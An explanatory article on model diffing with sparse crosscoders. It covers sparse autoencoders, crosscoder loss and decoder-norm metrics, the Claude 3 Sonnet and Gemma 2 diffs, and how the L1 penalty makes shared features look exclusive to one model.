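# Using Crosscoders and Model Diffing to Find Features New to a Stronger Model

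## Features, and what it means for a stronger model to have a new one

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find what one represents and the other does not. Researchers mostly apply it to language models, usually to a model and its successor, such as a plain text predictor and the chat assistant trained from it, or a smaller and a larger model from the same developer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known tool for this, the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of internal signals for both models and sorts the entries into those the models share and those exclusive to one of them.

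Comparing a new model with its predecessor is attractive because it should reveal what the new model has gained, even if nobody thought to test for it. How far this holds depends a good deal on what counts as new.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its values at a given layer, for a given token, are activations, which are the data model diffing usually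 uses.

Individually, these numbers mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate the weights that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no reason for the 17th number in one model to correspond to the 17th number in a separately trained model.

Researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean or a sentence mentioning a bridge. The usual assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cautions that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions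 of the input, and that only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

A model also seems to need more features than it has dimensions. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, as long as few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it also represented extra features, using directions that were not perpendicular, despite some interference between them.

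It would explain why single neurons are such poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly right, we can interpret an activation vector by finding a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set, called a dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a long list of numbers, one per dictionary entry, or latent, with almost all of them zero. Each latent has a decoder direction, and the decoder approximates the original vector by adding up these directions, each scaled by its latent's number. Training penalises the reconstruction error and adds an L1 penalty on the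 total activation, which keeps most of the numbers at zero.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized production model. They found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, one for popular tourist attractions and one for transit infrastructure. Those came from dictionaries of different sizes, but suppose a single dictionary held all three, and take the token "bridge" in a sentence about a holiday in San Francisco. With invented numbers, its activation vector x might come out as

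x ≈ b + 6 · d(Golden Gate Bridge) + 2 · d(tourist attractions) + 1 · d(transit infrastructure)

where b is a constant offset, each d is a decoder direction, and every other latent in the dictionary sits at zero.

Real decompositions are messier. In the Claude dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may have been missing. A difference between two models can be in that missing part, where no list of latents would show it.

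Much of the literature also uses "feature" for both latents and features. A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary. It may match something the model represents, part of something, or nothing. For example, about 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

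### Finding out what a latent does

The texts on which a latent activates give only correlational evidence of what it does. To test its causal effect, researchers steer the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs, and observe how the output changes. In the best-known case, Anthropic's *golden gate claude*, amplifying the bridge latent made Claude's answers focus on the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying a latent tests whether its direction can change the output, while suppressing it tests whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a latent in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled "American exceptionalism". Amplifying it pushed the model towards strong assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the model doesn't seem to rely on it, at least on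 the prompts tried.

A dictionary with a million latents is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. In automated interpretation, one model (the explainer) receives texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model (the scorer) uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active in new texts. In "detection", the scorer classifies whole passages as activating or non-activating. In "simulation", it predicts an activation value for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a newer variant in which an agent generates, refines and ranks several hypotheses about a latent.

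There are reasons to doubt these scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that larger scoring models give higher marks, on average, to the same descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the pipeline one choice at a time on two models. On the smaller model, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. When they redrew the examples, the new list of the ten best-explained latents overlapped with the old one no more than about chance level on three of their four metrics. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so they can still support a claim that a dictionary is interpretable overall. But model diffing depends on particular latents, and a label on one latent is a hypothesis until someone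 has tested it more than once.

### Why compare models at all

When a developer has studied one model thoroughly and now has a stronger one, the tools from the first study work less well on the stronger model than one might hope.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Training one takes labelled examples, so someone must already have the property in mind. Another tool is the list of latents from the old model's SAE. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on a base model mostly transferred to its fine-tuned version, so the old list is still useful, for example for finding an old latent that activates in unfamiliar contexts. But its directions were fitted to the old model's activations. If the stronger model has a direction the old one lacked, the old SAE will either leave it in the reconstruction error or approximate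 it with latents that mean something else, and the new direction will go unidentified. Behavioural tests can also miss new features, because people write them to check for things they already have in mind. Anthropic calls what these tests leave out "unknown unknowns".

Software engineers met a version of this problem long ago. Nobody approves an update by rereading a million lines of code; a "diff" tool picks out the fifty lines that changed, and the reviewer reads those. Model diffing is the same idea applied to networks. According to Lindsey and colleagues, OpenAI's Clarity team first articulated it in 2018, and Chris Olah, who led that team, pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year. (Olah is also an author of the crosscoder paper, so this is partly the originators' own account, and the paper credits Roger Grosse with arriving at the idea independently.)

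*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is a 2019 write-up of exchanges with Olah, whose writer says the interpretation is their own. It describes the team's early aim as finding a systematic way to compare models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions". One proposed use was to follow a single model through training so that an overseer could inspect how it was changing.

The analogy to a text diff is imperfect because a text diff relies on both versions of a program using the same characters. Two networks have no such common units, and separately trained ones do not even share coordinates. We therefore have to match parts of one model to parts of the other before we can list the differences, and this matching causes most of the technical difficulty in model diffing.

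### Stronger how, and new in what sense

"Stronger" covers several relationships between models, and they differ in how hard the matching is.

The easiest case is fine-tuning, where a developer takes a base model that predicts text and trains it further, for instance to hold conversations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's small Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The two models began from the same weights, and fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so we expect a limited set of changes. The chat model is "stronger" only in a loose sense, because it is more useful but may not represent more.

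A model can also be stronger because it was trained for longer. The comparison is then between two checkpoints, which are copies saved during the same training run. The Clarity team had this kind of comparison in mind for its overseer.

The stronger model can also be larger than the weaker one. The two models' activation vectors may then have different lengths, and the middle layer of one model may have no obvious counterpart in the other. A smaller model can lack something entirely, as induction heads show, although they are a mechanism rather than a feature. These are components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied, they developed only in models with at least two attention layers.

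"New" needs even more care, because people use it for three different findings.

A *new direction* is a representation in one model with no linear counterpart in the other. Minder and colleagues found a latent that activates when the user states something false, and their crosscoder assigned it to the chat version of Gemma alone. The chat model has a direction for this that, as far as the method can detect, the base model lacks.

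A *new use* is an old representation that is active in new contexts. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, they found a few thousand shared latents whose decoder directions in the two models were barely aligned or even opposed. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using a concept from the base model "in a new way", but had not investigated this in depth. These latents are therefore possible but unconfirmed examples of a new use.

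A *new concept* is an idea that the other model does not represent at all. A clear, though artificial, example is the network with two dimensions that dropped three of its five features. A network with five dimensions, given the same task, has room for all five, so three of them are new concepts relative to the smaller network. Nobody has a list of features for a real language model, but here the experimenters wrote the list themselves, so they could be sure by checking whether each feature's direction had zero length.

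New concepts make the subject both exciting and worrying. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports Olah's guess that models become easier to interpret as they improve, up to around human level, and then begin to use "still crisp but now quite alien concepts". If he is right, the latents most worth finding in a very strong model are those an explainer has no ready words for.

### Why a new direction need not be a new concept

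When diffing methods work, they detect a new direction in the stronger model, which is not necessarily a new concept.

A weaker model might have one direction for "this statement is false" and another for "the user is speaking", each of which is either on (1) or off (0). A stronger model has both, plus a third direction for "the user has said something false", which is on only when the other two are. No weighted sum of the first two, with or without a constant, reproduces the third. To give 0 when both are off, the constant must be 0; to give 0 when only one is on, each weight must be 0; and then the sum is also 0 when both are on. The third direction therefore has no linear counterpart in the weaker model, and a perfect diffing method would be right to report it. But the same information can be computed from the weaker model's two directions with a simple nonlinear step, which is to add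 their values, subtract 1, and set any negative result to zero. We don't know whether the same is true of Gemma's base model and its chat version, but the discovery of the chat latent doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic illustrates the same point, perhaps by accident, when it compares model-exclusive features to words that exist in only one language, such as the French *dépaysement*. It explains the word in English as the feeling of being in a foreign country, so English can evidently express the idea without having a word for it.

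Differences in depth cause a similar confusion. Models build features up over several layers, so a direction missing from the weaker model's middle layer may appear a few layers later. Someone who compared the models only at the middle layer would mistake that feature for one new to the stronger model.

New uses can also pass for new directions, and with a crosscoder this is close to built in. A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for both models. It therefore has no way to record that an old latent now comes on in extra situations in one model only, and one way for it to account for the extra situations is a separate latent exclusive to that model. Minder and colleagues say plainly that they cannot tell truly novel latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted. (Some apparently exclusive latents are not even new directions, but by-products of how the crosscoder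 was trained.)

A concept is new only if the weaker model lacks it, which a diff alone cannot show. However, a diff does provide the labels needed to test for the concept in the weaker model. A researcher can record where the stronger model's latent is active, then train linear or slightly more complicated probes to predict those activations from the weaker model's activations at every layer. If a simple probe succeeds, the weaker model already had the concept. If every probe fails, that is evidence that the concept is new, though the strength of that evidence depends on the range of probes the researcher tried.

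## How a crosscoder builds one dictionary for two models

Before anyone can probe a weaker model for a latent, they need a way to find that latent in the stronger model and show that it has no match in the weaker one. The obvious method, training a separate SAE on each model and pairing latents that activate on the same texts, can find false differences because SAE training is partly random. Two SAEs can divide the same features differently, so a latent may lack a partner only because the dictionaries differ.

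Lindsey and colleagues raised this problem while comparing the layers of a single model. They solved it by matching features during training, with one dictionary for all the layers. A crosscoder for model diffing uses the same method on two models instead of several layers.

### From paired activations to a single code

Training starts by running the same text through both models and recording each token's activation vector at a chosen layer. If the models split text into the same tokens, each token gives a pair of vectors, aᴬ from model A and aᴮ from model B. A reply under the main open replication summarizes the rest as joining the two vectors end to end and training an SAE on the combined vector, which is twice as long. This summary leaves out only a detail in the sparsity penalty.

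The two sets of activations should be on a similar scale. If model B's vectors were ten times as long as model A's, model B's squared errors would be about a hundred times as large, and the dictionary would mostly describe model B. In their work on layers, Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately so that every layer contributed comparably to the training loss.

The encoder turns the pair of vectors into one list of latent activations:

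f = ReLU(Eᴬaᴬ + Eᴮaᴮ + c)

Here Eᴬ and Eᴮ are learned matrices with one row per latent, c is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each latent i gets a single activation fᵢ, which depends on both models' vectors. The decoder then rebuilds each model's vector from the same list, using a separate direction for each model:

âᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

âᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

The hats mark approximations, bᴬ and bᴮ are constant offsets, and dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the two decoder directions of latent i.

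Suppose A is a base model and B is the chat model trained from it, and a user claims that the Golden Gate Bridge is in Chicago. With invented numbers, the reconstructions at one token might be

âᴬ = bᴬ + 6 · dᴬ(Golden Gate Bridge)

âᴮ = bᴮ + 6 · dᴮ(Golden Gate Bridge) + 3 · dᴮ(user has said something false)

The latent for false statements has an activation of 3 here, shared by both models. It is missing from the first line because its direction in the base model has zero length, so it adds nothing there. An exclusive latent, like this one, has a direction of substantial length in one model and almost none in the other.

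This setup works even though the two models lack common coordinates. Lindsey and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who counted a feature as the same across layers if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder instead matches features that activate on the same data, even if their directions differ. Two separately trained models need not use the same direction for bridges, but if both represent bridges, those representations should both be active on texts about bridges.

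### Why the penalty adds the two norms

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write it for two models in a form equivalent to this:

loss = ‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty has to include the norms. Without them, training could make every activation tiny and every direction longer to match, which would bring the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstructions.

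For model diffing, it matters that the penalty adds the two norms. An alternative is to treat the two directions as one long vector and use its joint norm, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). The two choices penalize sharing differently. The table gives the penalty per unit of activation, leaving out λ.

| What the dictionary contains | Sum of norms | Joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| One latent with norms 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
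| One latent with norms 1 and 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.001 |
| One latent with norms 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two latents, one with norms 1 and 0, the other with 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under the joint norm, the sparsity penalty is 1.41 when one shared latent covers both models and 2 when two exclusive latents do, so sharing reduces the penalty by about 30%. Under the sum, the penalty is 2 either way.

The difference is larger for weak directions. Take a latent that belongs to model A, with a norm of 1, and add a direction of norm 0.05 in model B. The sum goes up by 0.05 and the joint norm by only about 0.00125, a fortieth as much. Under the joint norm, then, even a tiny improvement in reconstructing model B is enough to keep the extra direction. Under the sum, the direction survives only if the improvement is worth its full length, and otherwise training shrinks it to zero. (This can also remove a weak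 direction that model B really does use, which is one way the L1 penalty creates false differences.)

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that, consistent with the arithmetic, summing the norms encourages exclusive latents in practice, while computing one joint norm over both models does not produce them. However, the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents. Lindsey and colleagues say it may be the better choice for someone who doesn't need to find exclusive latents or to compare the loss with that of ordinary SAEs.

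Many newer crosscoders replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. Minder and colleagues' version ranks all the latent activations in a batch of n inputs and keeps the top nk, so an average of k latents stay active per input. It multiplies each activation by the same sum of decoder norms before ranking, so the norms still affect which activations it keeps, but training no longer pushes the norms down directly. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses BatchTopK, citing evidence that the L1 penalty tends to make shared features look exclusive to one model.

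### Measuring which model a latent belongs to

A standard crosscoder doesn't label its latents as shared or exclusive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that nothing in training enforces exclusivity and that researchers assess it afterwards from the decoder norms. They use two formulas, both credited in the literature to Lindsey and colleagues.

The relative decoder norm is a share. For model B it is

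R = ‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

The other version, which Minder and colleagues use, is a normalised difference:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖dᴮ‖ − ‖dᴬ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖))

Both give 0 for a latent with no direction in model B, 0.5 for one with equal norms, and 1 for one with no direction in model A. In between they differ. For a latent with a norm of 1.0 in model B and 0.05 in model A,

R = 1.0 / 1.05 ≈ 0.952

Δ = ½ · (1 + 0.95 / 1.0) = 0.975

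The choice of formula can change how a latent is classified. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under their definition, a chat-only latent's base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. Applying the same cut-off to the share would lower that limit to a ninth. A latent with a chat norm of 1.0 and a base norm of 0.15 would therefore be chat-only by the difference (0.925) but unclassified by the share (0.870). Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set stricter limits, at 0.05 and 0.95. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are directly comparable only if the formula and cut-offs match.

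The midpoint of the scale can also shift. Minder and colleagues found that activations had larger norms in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which moved the whole distribution of shares towards the chat side. A share slightly above 0.5 may therefore reflect this general difference in scale rather than the latent's importance to either model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* calls the share a "model attribution score", extends it to any number of models, and corrects for their width, the number of dimensions in their activation vectors.

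Lindsey and colleagues also used relative norms to study a single step inside one model. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. They trained a crosscoder on an MLP's input and output vectors, with an encoder that could read only the input. Some latents were on the input side only, some were on both sides, and some were on the output side only, which they call newly computed. One newly computed latent activated on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents that each responded to particular words of this kind. As in the earlier example of a user's false statement, the latent was exclusive to one side even though the other side contained everything needed to compute it.

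*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) calls the relative decoder norm the standard heuristic for finding exclusive latents. It is only a heuristic because a norm near zero in model A means only that the crosscoder did not use this latent to reconstruct model A's activations. Model A may still represent the feature, for instance through other latents or in the part of its activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

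### The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison

Lindsey and colleagues published the first crosscoder diff of a production model in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They wanted to know whether the crosscoder would separate what the models share from what fine-tuning had added or removed.

Plotted by relative norm, the latents formed three obvious clusters: one for the base model, one for the fine-tuned model, and a much larger one for both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Together these make up about 1% of the dictionary, which fits the expectation that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's representations in place. Examining only the exclusive latents reduces the number to read by a factor of about a hundred, although eight to ten thousand is still a lot.

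The clusters would be stronger evidence if a crosscoder produced them only when the models differed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with synthetic activations for two imaginary models, built from shared and exclusive features specified in advance. The crosscoder recovered the same three-cluster pattern, so we should expect this pattern when exclusive features exist. The test doesn't show that every latent in an outer cluster belongs there, and with the L1 penalty many do not.

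Some latents exclusive to the base model represented kinds of human-assistant exchanges that Claude's training discourages. One activated on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. A base model has to predict all sorts of text, which would explain why it represents these exchanges. A model trained to be one particular assistant might stop representing them.

However, Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They had more success when they started from tokens of interest and inspected the latents active there, often finding clear ones. This is useful for investigating a known behaviour, but model diffing was meant to work without someone choosing the tokens. They describe their results as mixed overall and ask readers to treat the note like results presented at a lab meeting.

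The same note includes a preliminary crosscoder across three model sizes, but only the Sonnet diff compares a model with its fine-tuned version.

### Shared latents that point in different directions

Sorting latents by norm ignores where their directions point. A latent can have equally long directions in both models, and so count as shared, while the directions themselves disagree. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

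cos(dᴬ, dᴮ) = (dᴬ · dᴮ) / (‖dᴬ‖ ‖dᴮ‖)

The cosine similarity between a feature's two decoder directions is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Nothing in the loss requires the two directions to match, so any value is possible. The comparison makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights. For two models trained separately, a low value would be unremarkable, because the same feature could have a different direction in each model.

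In the Sonnet diff, almost all shared latents were highly aligned, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that they had the same meaning and function in both models. The few thousand possible new uses from the previous section were the exceptions, with low or negative similarity. Each model had about as many exclusive latents, so reading only those could miss a sizeable part of the difference.

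Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied this group in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, comparing a base version with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The similarities peaked near 1, with a broad tail that reached below zero. The low-similarity latents often activated in specific contexts and tended to respond to single tokens, while the exclusive latents were often active across seemingly unrelated contexts. The researchers could also produce the tail in synthetic data by rotating shared features further between the two imaginary models, which lowered the measured similarities. They say this supports interpreting the low-similarity latents as the "same features, used differently".

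The experiment confirms that a crosscoder can match a feature whose direction has rotated, but it doesn't show that a rotated feature has a new use. A feature might move to a different direction while the later layers that use it adjust to match, leaving its role unchanged. Something similar seems to happen inside a single model. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most latents drift substantially from layer to layer, and they suggest that MLPs pass many features along, changing only their direction.

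Steering could help distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could add the latent's base direction to the base model and its fine-tuned direction to the fine-tuned model, at matched strengths, and compare the effects. If both models' outputs changed in the same way, the feature probably just moved. If they changed differently, the fine-tuned model more likely uses the feature in a new way, though fine-tuning could also have altered the later layers in ways unrelated to the latent.

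### The open replication on Gemma 2

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders could not check the Sonnet diff directly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released the crosscoder and its training code (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024).

Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and an L1 coefficient of 2. They trained it on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens. Half the tokens came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They skipped the special token at the start of each sequence because its activations typically have unusually large norms, which they feared would destabilise training or use up latents.

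Conversations given to Gemma's chat model normally contain special control tokens that mark who is speaking, but these tokens often broke the base model. Using them for the chat model alone would have given the two models different text, so Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both. But they suspected that some chat features activate mostly on the control tokens, and a crosscoder trained on plain labels would have little chance of finding those features.

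On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. When the team replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, the loss on text prediction rose by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. The crosscoder recovered about 95% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, which is a very low bar. Kissane and colleagues considered the crosscoder good enough for research but saw substantial room for improvement. Here too, some of the differences between the models may lie in the 22% of variance that the reconstructions missed.

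The main results replicated. The latents again fell mostly into three clusters, and the vast majority of shared latents, which the team defined as having relative norms between 0.3 and 0.7, had closely aligned directions, though some again had very low or negative similarity. So the overall pattern isn't specific to Claude or to Anthropic's code. But both teams used the L1 penalty, so the replication would also reproduce any errors that the penalty causes.

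The team looked at only a handful of latents and, like Anthropic, picked out the most interesting. One latent exclusive to the base model seemed to activate when the assistant began to respond to an instruction. Another, exclusive to the chat model, seemed to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the response began. Shared latents were easier to interpret but less interesting. For example, one activated at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

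Kissane and colleagues suggested that base-only latents like these exist because fine-tuning may need to "delete" outdated representations of conversations between users and assistants and replace them. A commenter on the post suggested that fine-tuning might instead leave such a feature switched on all the time. The crosscoder could then absorb the feature into the chat model's constant offset, which has no sparsity penalty, and the latent would appear to be missing from the chat model even though the feature was always active there. The relative norm would be the same in either case.

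### Why both models can have similar exclusive latents

In the replication, Gemma's chat model had about 225 exclusive latents and its base model only about 60, whereas the two Claude models in the Sonnet diff had similar numbers to each other. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma itself or from their training setup.

Whenever Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Anthropic's models, they found nearly the same number of latents on each side. This is odd, because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many features as it adds. The interpretable latents on the two sides were also similar. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, both sets activated in similar contexts, on examples of chatbot behaviour.

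The crosscoder doesn't seem to force this balance. In the synthetic experiments, the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the true proportions, and Gemma's numbers were unequal too. The authors suspected that their training data contained too many chat transcripts, which might bring out chatbot latents in both models. But when they trained on data without transcripts, the total number of exclusive latents fell by only about 20%, and the two models' counts remained balanced.

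A more promising explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a feature is active. Suppose the base model has a feature for an assistant refusing a request. After fine-tuning, a similar feature might also depend on what the human asked for. The two versions would then activate on overlapping but different sets of tokens, which a single crosscoder latent cannot represent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this by drawing two models' features from a common pool and varying how often each feature was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model.

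If this happened in Claude, some of the exclusive latents come in pairs, one in each model, for roughly the same concept. Each pair would count as one feature lost and one gained, although fine-tuning had only changed the contexts in which the model used the concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the balance. Before treating a latent exclusive to the stronger model as new, a researcher can therefore search the weaker model's exclusive latents for one that activates in similar contexts.

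## Why a shared feature can look exclusive to one model

Minder and colleagues ran a similar search on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but matched latents by direction instead of by context. In a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, they found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, both latents were often strongly active on the same text. One shared latent could have represented most of what such a pair represented, so the apparent difference between the models came largely from the crosscoder.

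"Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning" describes two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature of both models look exclusive to one. In Complete Shrinkage, training removes a latent's weak base-model direction, even though the base model uses it. In Latent Decoupling, the chat model gets its own latent for the feature, while other latents represent it in the base model. Both produce a latent with a base-model direction close to zero, just as a feature new to the chat model would.

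### Complete Shrinkage

Take a single latent that doesn't overlap with any other, and hold its activation fixed at f. Let c be the decoder norm that would reproduce the feature exactly in one of the models, and d the norm that training settles on. The part of the loss that depends on d is

(fc − fd)² + λfd

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The derivative with respect to d is −2f²(c − d) + λf, which is zero when d = c − λ/(2f). A norm can't be negative, so the optimum is

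d = max(0, c − λ/(2f))

The loss adds the two models' norms, so this calculation applies to each model separately, and the penalty subtracts the same amount from both norms, stopping at 0. With f = 1 and λ = 0.3, that amount is 0.15. If the feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, the chat direction has a norm of 0.85 and the base direction has a norm of 0. The feature still contributes 0.1 to the base model's activations, but that 0.1 is now part of the reconstruction error. In general, a model's direction has norm 0 whenever the feature's contribution to that model, fc, is at most λ/2.

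This latent would count as chat-only even without the penalty, because its exact norms of 1.0 and 0.1 give a normalised difference of 0.95, above Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9. But the penalty also pushes less extreme latents above the cut-off. If the base contribution is 0.3, the exact norms give a difference of 0.85, so the latent should be unclassified. The penalty shrinks the norms to 0.85 and 0.15, which raises the difference to about 0.91, and the latent counts as chat-only.

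Researchers knew about this effect before crosscoders existed. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant subtraction for ordinary SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small open language model, and the reconstructed vectors averaged less than 90% of the originals' length in every layer but the last. They compared this shrinkage to the lasso, regression with an L1 penalty, which statisticians have long known selects a few variables and also shrinks their coefficients. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the problem by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are.

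Shrinkage makes the reconstruction too weak in an ordinary SAE, and in a crosscoder it can also change which model a latent seems to belong to.

### Latent Decoupling

One shared latent incurs the same L1 penalty as an equivalent pair of base-only and chat-only latents, and it produces the same reconstructions. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, even though the pair makes one shared feature look like two features, each exclusive to one model.

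More realistically, the two models use a feature in contexts that only partly overlap. Minder and colleagues say that the crosscoder should ideally learn three latents for such a feature: a shared one for contexts where both models use it, and an exclusive one for each model's remaining contexts. But two latents can represent the feature just as well if the chat-only latent is active whenever the chat model uses it and the base-only latent is active whenever the base model does. The table compares the two solutions per unit of activation, with norms of 1.

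| Models using the feature | L1 penalty, three latents | L1 penalty, two latents | Active latents, three-latent solution | Active latents, two-latent solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row. The two-latent solution also frees a dictionary entry, which training can use to reduce the loss elsewhere, so L1 training may slightly favor this solution. The resulting chat-only latent is exclusive to the chat model on only some of the texts that activate it.

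The two solutions differ under BatchTopK because it limits the number of active latents. When both models use the feature, the three-latent solution takes up one slot and the two-latent solution takes up two. The shared latent is also more likely to be selected because its two norms give it twice the ranking score of either exclusive latent.

BatchTopK should prevent Complete Shrinkage too. Without the λ term, the loss in the earlier derivation is (fc − fd)², which is smallest when d = c. The base direction keeps its norm of 0.1 because a small direction adds no penalty once the latent is selected. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses BatchTopK for these reasons, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines it with a set of latents designated in advance as shared.

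The 109 pairs show that decoupling happens, but they are a poor measure of how often. They make up only about 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents in that crosscoder. However, several base latents might together represent a decoupled feature, so that no single one matches the chat-only latent's direction. To find these cases, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on finding a single matching base latent.

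### Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations, regardless of its decoder norms. Minder and colleagues adapted the idea from Wright and Sharkey, who corrected shrinkage in trained SAEs by giving each latent an adjustable scaling factor.

Let fᵢ be the latent's activation on token i, d its decoder direction in the chat model, and hᵢ the base model's activation vector. The method finds the number β that makes βfᵢd the best approximation of hᵢ over many tokens, by minimising

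Σᵢ ‖βfᵢd − hᵢ‖²

Multiplied out, this is β²‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2β Σᵢ fᵢ(d · hᵢ), plus a term that doesn't depend on β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ(d · hᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The numerator adds up how far the base activations extend along d when the latent is active. The denominator is what this sum would be if the latent's full contribution were present on every token. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives a second β, and the ratio ν is the base β divided by the chat β. ν is near 0 when the latent explains almost nothing in the base model and near 1 when it explains about as much there as in the chat model. Minder and colleagues use the ratio because superposition can make even a chat-specific latent overlap with other features, which raises the base model's β above zero.

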